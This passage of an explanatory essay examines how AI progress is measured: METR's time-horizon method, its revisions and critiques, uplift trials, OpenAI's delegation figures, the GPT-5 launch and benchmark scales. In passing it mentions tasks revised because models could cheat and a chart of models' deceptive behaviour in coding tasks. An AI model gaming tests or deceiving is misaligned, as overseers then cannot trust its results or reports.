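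METR timed skilled people doing the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one tester takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR had no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimated the length.

Each model then attempts the same tasks, typically eight times each, using software that lets it type commands into a computer. A program scores every attempt, and METR counts it as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

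P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's probability of success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model has an even chance of success. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable.

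Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than 60 minutes, so the chance of success is σ(0.7 × 2) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore about 15 minutes. The same formula gives its chances on other tasks:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
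| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

METR gives less weight to similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. Each task in a family of 16 has a quarter of the weight of a task on its own, so the family counts as four tasks. To find the margin of error, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts at random, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

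The hours in a model's time horizon describe how long tasks take humans, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. People often take the horizon to be how long a model can work by itself. One of the paper's main authors corrected this misreading in a note on the method's limitations, which METR published about nine months after the paper.

### Four rounds of results

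The 2025 paper covered 13 models released since 2019. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. Horizons measured at an 80% success rate were roughly a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

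In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite | 95% interval, new suite |
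|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, but METR had reused the old estimates for models before GPT-4. The measured doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations covered mostly the same models. The change of tasks had lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which made the trend line steeper.

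Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally but still thought the result was impressive. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The benchmark was close to saturation because few tasks were left that were hard enough to distinguish Opus 4.6 from a better model.

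METR therefore added much longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did less well on tasks that needed judgment.

The doubling time matters a great deal for planning. A time horizon has to double about 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours to 167. That would take about a year and a half if each doubling took seven months, but less than ten months if each took 3.6.

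### Why repetition reveals a trend

METR gives every model in a comparison the same tasks and counts every attempt, including unremarkable successes and failures. A viral screenshot shows a single attempt that people saw because of its outcome.

The model in the worked example, with a time horizon of one hour, would fail about 6% of four-minute tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon and the same β would fail about 0.4% of them, a fifteenth as often, but screenshots of its failures would look much the same.

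Repeated measurements can reveal a trend even when each one is rough. Suppose GPT-4's true time horizon was 6.9 minutes, the top of its January 2026 interval, and Opus 4.5's was 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval. The horizon would still have grown 25-fold in 32 months, doubling about every seven months. On the central estimates, it grew 91-fold, doubling about every five months. The chart is little help in comparing Opus 4.5 with a rival released the same month, as METR says in its limitations note, but this kind of error is far too small to explain the growth since 2023.

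The choice of tasks also helps reduce a common bias against models. Test makers often keep the questions that current models get wrong, which makes models look worse compared with people. Kwa and colleagues say they didn't try to make most of their tasks as hard as possible for people or AI, and they wrote the shortest ones before seeing how any model did. According to the limitations note, there is still a milder selection effect. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, so the suite may favor skills that are about to improve.

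### The people behind the human times

The human times are the weakest part of the method. The 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of these attempts, 558 were on tasks from HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, and only 286 of those succeeded. METR left the failures out of its averages because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

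These times are very uncertain. METR (2026) calculated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The testers were skilled professionals, but engineers at the leading AI companies would probably have been faster.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, which METR had not done. This widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. Taking account of failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that a tester fails after three hours probably takes longer than three hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But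 the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If all METR's testers worked at half the speed of a typical professional, every human time would be twice as long as it should be, and so would every model's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line would move up by one doubling and keep the same slope, because log₂(2h) = 1 + log₂ h.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. If the measured time horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, it has doubled four times, or once every four months. But if the one-hour tasks really take an hour and the 16-hour tasks take only eight, it has doubled three times, or once every 5.3 months. METR suspects this kind of error because, when estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are likely to include many overestimates. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the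 other direction, but couldn't test it without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Marcus and Davis, who had tested GPT-3 in 2020, raised a more basic objection in 2025. They argued that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. This is true of many individual tasks, such as counting identical items, which models have trouble with. But on average, models succeed less often on METR's longer tasks, and the method depends only on that average relationship.

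Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

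GPT-4 was near the bottom of that flat stretch in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by early 2025, so some of the growth in time horizon between them required little improvement in ability. Task difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes, so the growth from one hour to 12 hours required substantial improvement.

### Few long tasks

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its result for Opus 4.6 depended on choices in the analysis. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the model's estimated time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the estimate by only 5% to 10%.

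The note also explained a mistake that METR had corrected earlier that month. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and exaggerated the time horizons of recent models. Removing the penalty cut those horizons by up to 20%.

Strange failures on easy tasks, the kind that make a model look foolish to the public, can similarly raise its estimated 50% time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. A steep curve would predict almost no such failures, so the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

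Other reasonable curves gave 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, well within the original interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and only adding more long tasks can reduce the uncertainty from task choice.

Such tasks are expensive to build, and it isn't clear what some of them would measure. Cotra points out that a test with 100 simple sums may take a child an hour, but it consists of 100 thirty-second tasks. Much of a month-long software project may similarly consist of shorter jobs that a team could divide up. If so, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might handle much longer projects by splitting them, and a horizon of several months would be a smaller advance than it sounds. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

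### Software, tidy tasks and judgment

Time horizons differ widely between kinds of work. According to METR's limitations note, they are fairly similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, largely because models perceive images poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The chart therefore doesn't show when AI will be able to do an accountant's or a nurse's job.

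Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, require no prior knowledge of a company's code and involve no colleagues, and a program can score the results. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a situation that changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. This suggests that messiness lowers models' performance without slowing their improvement, although none of the tasks were as messy as a real job.

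Reinforcement learning may widen the gap. It trains models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when software can check them. Developers could also train on any task that METR can score automatically, so the chart may track the skills that are easiest to improve.

The November update included work that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but it now rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two ratings suggest rapid improvement, but there are too few tasks of this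 kind to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and got a similar result, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

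A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR can't simply publish a 99% time horizon instead. The limitations note estimates that this would take about 300 very varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

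### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's own trial with working programmers seemed to contradict its chart. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 real tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

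The best models of the time had time horizons of about an hour, measured by how long someone new to the code would take. Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of problems in METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes an outsider an hour takes a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. The developers in the trial knew their projects very well, so a model with a one-hour horizon was of little use to them.

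The trial also differed from METR's chart in what it measured. The chart shows what a model can do alone, whereas the trial timed a person working with a model, including the time spent writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. Checking a wrong answer and then doing the job by hand takes longer than doing it by hand from the start. The trial was good evidence that AI tools slowed these developers in early 2025, but it covered only one period, so it couldn't show whether the tools were improving.

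METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and announced the new data in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It believed that AI was probably speeding up developers more than in early 2025 but could not estimate the speedup reliably. Some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study, so METR probably lost many of the tasks where AI helped most. This is also a selection effect, and it makes AI look less useful than it is.

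A later pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released four months after Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, an optimization problem, and recent models are especially strong at that kind of work. But it directly compared how much two generations of models help people, which the 2025 trial could not do.

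### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its measurements of particular activities suggested.

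The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that when OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished only 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

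The September and November claims are compatible, because a system that can do some well-defined tasks lasting days may still fail half of the shorter jobs that busy people give it. But anyone who heard only about the intern would have overestimated the agents.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also evidence about the trend. On METR's curve with a β of 0.7, that improvement on tasks of a fixed length requires the time horizon to double about 1.5 times. Over seven or eight months, that is about one doubling every five months, slower than METR's latest estimate but faster than its original one.

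OpenAI's tasks were not fixed, however. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. People may also learn which jobs suit an agent and stop delegating the rest, which would exaggerate the progress. METR's tasks are less realistic, but they don't change in response to what users think a model can do.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people. He compares time horizons at 80% success. In the main comparison, extrapolations from the chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Another comparison extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September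 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

The 26.7-hour figure is an estimated time horizon converted from a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. METR's result in November was up to 27 hours at 50% success, a much less demanding threshold than 80%. In the worked example above, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to just under 7 hours at 80%, so the extrapolation was about 4 times as high as METR's measurements imply. METR's new tasks may be harder for models than its old ones of the same length, which would account for some of the difference.

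The next part of the gap is between METR's tasks and OpenAI's. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of about 2.5 hours, or one-eleventh of 27 hours. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who know the company's code, this is the kind of difference METR found between contractors and maintainers. Messier tasks and stricter users probably contribute too.

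The rest comes from failures on short tasks. On the same curve, a 50% time horizon of 2.5 hours goes with an 80% horizon of about 38 minutes, but OpenAI's 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes. If 15% of delegated tasks failed regardless of length, because the request was unclear, the agent lacked access to something it needed, or the task was impossible, the success rate could never exceed 85%. A 50% horizon of 2.5 hours would then go with an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. The 15% is only an illustration, but it shows that a fairly small share of such tasks can cut the 80% horizon by more than half.

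These factors multiply to about 4 × 11 × 3 = 132, close to Naam's 133. This split is rough because it depends on the shape of the curve, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and real ones. Naam is therefore right about the level. A manager who saw a 27-hour time horizon and gave an agent three days of ordinary office work would usually be disappointed.

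Naam's argument about the trend is weaker. OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the extrapolations or AI 2027 predicted, but that is only four months of data from one company, and the tasks changed during that period. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and November. Agents may have been learning to do longer tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on short ones, which would explain both results and would limit any use of AI where nobody checks the work.

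More companies would have to publish such figures regularly to settle the matter. Naam complains that Anthropic has released much less detail than OpenAI, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

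## The launch of GPT-5 and the belief that progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five months after METR began publishing time horizons. METR's estimate for the new model was above the long-run trend, but the launch persuaded many people that AI progress had stalled, and some officials in Washington soon adopted that view.

### A bad first day

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "a legitimate Ph.D.-level expert in anything", according to The Week's *GPT-5*. Users quickly caught the model making old mistakes. It miscounted the b's in "blueberry", and Sherwood News reported that it listed Indiana and Illinois among US states with an R in their names. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* quotes an article in The Register about a map of the United States that had the right shapes but many wrong names, such as "Onegon". The letter miscounting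 probably had the same cause as the "strawberry" error, and drawing legible words in a picture is a different skill from knowing the names of the states.

OpenAI's own presentation also contained errors. Landymore's *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors* called several of its bar charts "horribly inaccurate nonsense". One chart compared how often two models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. It listed GPT-5 at 50% and the older o3 at 47.4%, but o3 had by far the taller bar. Somatirtha's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* gave the correct figure for GPT-5 as 16.5%, so the mistaken number had made GPT-5 look more deceptive than it was. Altman blamed human error by tired staff, according to VentureBeat.

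GPT-5 was a group of models, and ChatGPT used a "router" to decide which model should answer each question and whether it should reason first. The router broke for part of the first day, so people with hard questions could get a weaker model without knowing it, and a screenshot of the answer wouldn't show which model had written it. In a message that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

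OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, which many users were attached to. More than 4,000 of them signed a petition to bring it back, and OpenAI restored it within about a day. Quartz reported that the odds on the prediction market Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. The bet was on OpenAI's rank among its rivals, so the odds could have fallen that far even if the whole field was advancing quickly. Quartz also collected favorable reviews, including one from Simon Willison, who called GPT-5 "my new favorite model".

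### The case for a stall

The best argument for a stall didn't depend on any of these mistakes. The computer scientist Cal Newport made it in The New Yorker five days after the launch, in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He began with a 2020 OpenAI paper, which found that language models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. By late 2024, however, scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, was producing smaller improvements. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 with many times the computing power reportedly used for GPT-4, but it didn't significantly outperform its competitors.

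The companies then turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model, for example by rewarding correct answers. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought the later gains were narrow, like those from a software update, and mostly in areas such as programming. He doubted the reasoning benchmarks, partly because of Apple's puzzle study. He also quoted Gary Marcus, who hadn't heard many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

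This is a far stronger argument than a list of blunders because it proposes a cause. If the main source of improvement is running out, and its replacement works only where software can check the answers, overall progress should slow. METR's trial, published the month before, had also found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

People who expected very capable AI accepted part of the argument. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) agreed that pretraining seemed to be delivering weaker returns and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. But it also examined how fast models had improved by other means, which Newport's article covered only briefly.

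### The measurements from August

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), fairly close to what the existing trend would have predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original tasks. Doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, would have brought the best model to about 97 minutes by August 7. Doubling every four months, a faster rate that seemed to have begun in 2024, would have brought it to about 145. GPT-5's result was much closer to the faster prediction. An estimate for a single model is too rough to settle which rate was right, but it showed no sign of a halt. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* said that autonomous abilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

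GPT-5's lead over its rivals was small. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model scored about the same as Google's and xAI's models on a set of PhD-level science questions, and below Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. On the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, it improved in line with the trend.

The Redwood Research post shows how a person can follow the measurements and still be disappointed. It estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But its author had seen a reasonable case for much faster growth, such as an eight-hour horizon by August, and therefore cut the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The author still took the same data as evidence that progress had not leveled off soon after GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*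 likewise attributed much of the talk about AI hitting a wall to people's expectations.

Progress did not slow over the next six months. In January 2026, Willison wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like "an inflection point", after which models could solve many harder coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate, five times GPT-5's. METR had changed some of its tasks by then, and the margin of error was very wide, but even the low end of the range, 5.3 hours, was more than double GPT-5's central estimate.

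### Many small releases

One reason the launch looked like a halt is that OpenAI had already released most of the improvement. Epoch AI found that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the second interval was about five months shorter. The horizon doubled roughly every six and a half months in the first interval and every six months in the second, so the pace had hardly changed.

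Very few people went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, o1 later that year and o3 in April 2025. METR put o3's time horizon at 94 minutes, so someone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 got a model with a horizon only about 1.5 times as long. If OpenAI had not released the models in between, users would have seen the horizon grow 25-fold when GPT-5 came out.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed first for about seven weeks. If progress is steady, a model that overtakes a seven-week-old leader will improve on it by about a seventh as much as a model that overtakes a year-old one.

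People who had used only GPT-4o, and not the reasoning models, should have noticed a larger difference. But because the router was broken, they might not have gotten the reasoning that made GPT-5 better.

### Benchmark saturation

Steady improvement can also look like a halt when a benchmark runs out of room. Scores often follow the logistic curve that METR also uses, which is shaped like a stretched S:

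score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the model's ability compared with the difficulty of the benchmark. Suppose that each new model raises x by exactly one:

| Ability, x | Score | Gain in points | Right answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 55 |

The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though ability grows just as fast throughout. A model that already answers most of the questions correctly can gain points only on the few it still gets wrong. The last column is more informative at high scores because it shows the number of right answers per wrong answer, which grows 2.7-fold at every step.

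By 2025, the benchmarks that had shown the large jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had little room left for improvement. Epoch AI notes that even before GPT-5, o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A later model could gain at most seven points on MMLU and one on HumanEval, and mistakes in the answer key reduce the possible gain further.

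On a very hard benchmark, by contrast, steady progress looks like a takeoff. As x rises from −4 to 0 in equal steps, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, so the gains grow from 3 points to 23. A company that wants an impressive chart can therefore choose a benchmark on which models have just begun to succeed, and a skeptic can choose one on which scores are already near the maximum.

### One scale for many benchmarks

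The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get around these limits by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded, explain the method. They assume that every score follows the same kind of curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is the logistic function from the previous example, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

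The links come from models evaluated on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 88% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 12% and model C scores 50% on a hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A, even though A and C were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

Real scores don't fit together so neatly. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing them. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

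These are some of the scores that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |

GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, released two months earlier, and almost 24 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend line for leading reasoning models was at 150.1 on the day of the launch, almost exactly GPT-5's score. Over the next six months the top score rose by 6.2 points, slightly less than the 7 points expected from the trend of 14 points a year.

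The index shows something close to a stall earlier, in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, when the top score rose by only 2.6 points. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true gain may have been larger. Still, Newport was probably right that progress slowed after GPT-4, though it had sped up again by the time his article appeared.

### Where progress accelerated

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress and found that the best fit was a change in April 2024. The leading models had been gaining 0.35 units a year on the study's original scale and afterwards gained 0.69, 1.95 times as fast. This is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. When the researchers ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The method only counted an acceleration as detected if the pace at least doubled, and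 the real data fell just short.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted several kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the later data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score from mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. By September, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year on the index and other models 6.

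The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. This supports Newport's point that the gains were narrower than before. The slower progress of non-reasoning models also fits what he wrote about pretraining. But he underestimated how much post-training could improve models in the areas where it worked.

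### Schrittwieser's argument from trends

In September 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser responded to talk of a stall in a blog post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He works at Anthropic, which profits when people expect rapid progress, but he based his argument on public data. He compared the situation to early 2020, when many people dismissed Covid-19 because case numbers were still low but doubling steadily. He thought commentators were making the same error by judging AI from its current mistakes or from the small difference between two consecutive models. He pointed to METR's chart and to GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations, and argued that it would be surprising if such long-running trends suddenly stopped. He predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026.

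The 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks passed eight hours in February 2026, ahead of his schedule. But his schedule was too optimistic about ordinary work. OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them that autumn.

The obvious objection is that exponential growth ends, as it did with Covid-19. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, so its total number of cases follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first. The growth rate on such a curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At one-eighth of the ceiling, the rate is still seven-eighths of its initial value, and measurements as noisy as METR's could easily miss the difference. In August 2025, the chart was therefore consistent with a ceiling of about 18 hours, only three doublings above GPT-5.

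METR says on its page that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. When only the early part of the curve is visible, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a sound reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 rules out a ceiling of 18 hours but not one of 200 hours.

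An argument for a slowdown needs a reason to expect one at a particular time. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in the computing power used for training may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from 2026, estimates that horizons had been growing tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been raising the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, which can't keep growing quickly once it is large. As of November 2026 the slowdown hadn't appeared, since METR's doubling time of 3.6 months equals tenfold growth a year.

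### Scales without a true unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that "how much better" has no definite answer, though both sides in this dispute assume it does. No measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50% better.

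Whether the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 depends on the scale. On an early version of Epoch AI's index, it was possibly twice as large. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, it was slightly smaller, at 4.6 doublings compared with 5.2. Measured in minutes, it was about 30 times as large, according to Lewis. All three results come from careful measurements, and people who felt that GPT-5 was a smaller step were not contradicting any fact about the models.

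Epoch AI's index has equal steps only because its makers assume a logistic curve, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Time horizons have a real unit, minutes of human work, but these minutes are not units of ability. Lewis points out that if they were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5.

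Lewis also noticed that the time horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks. If METR plotted the share of tasks that models complete instead of the time horizon, its curve would become two fairly straight lines, with a steeper one starting around 2024, much like Epoch AI's index. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may itself grow exponentially with its difficulty. A steady gain in ability would then produce an exponential rise in the horizon, and the exponential shape would reflect human working times as much as AI progress.

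Even the acceleration of 2024 could partly result from how progress was measured. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the first reasoning models, and they separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older benchmarks do. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. If both measures are distorted in the same way, their agreement doesn't confirm that progress accelerated. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, since the newer models may have improved faster.

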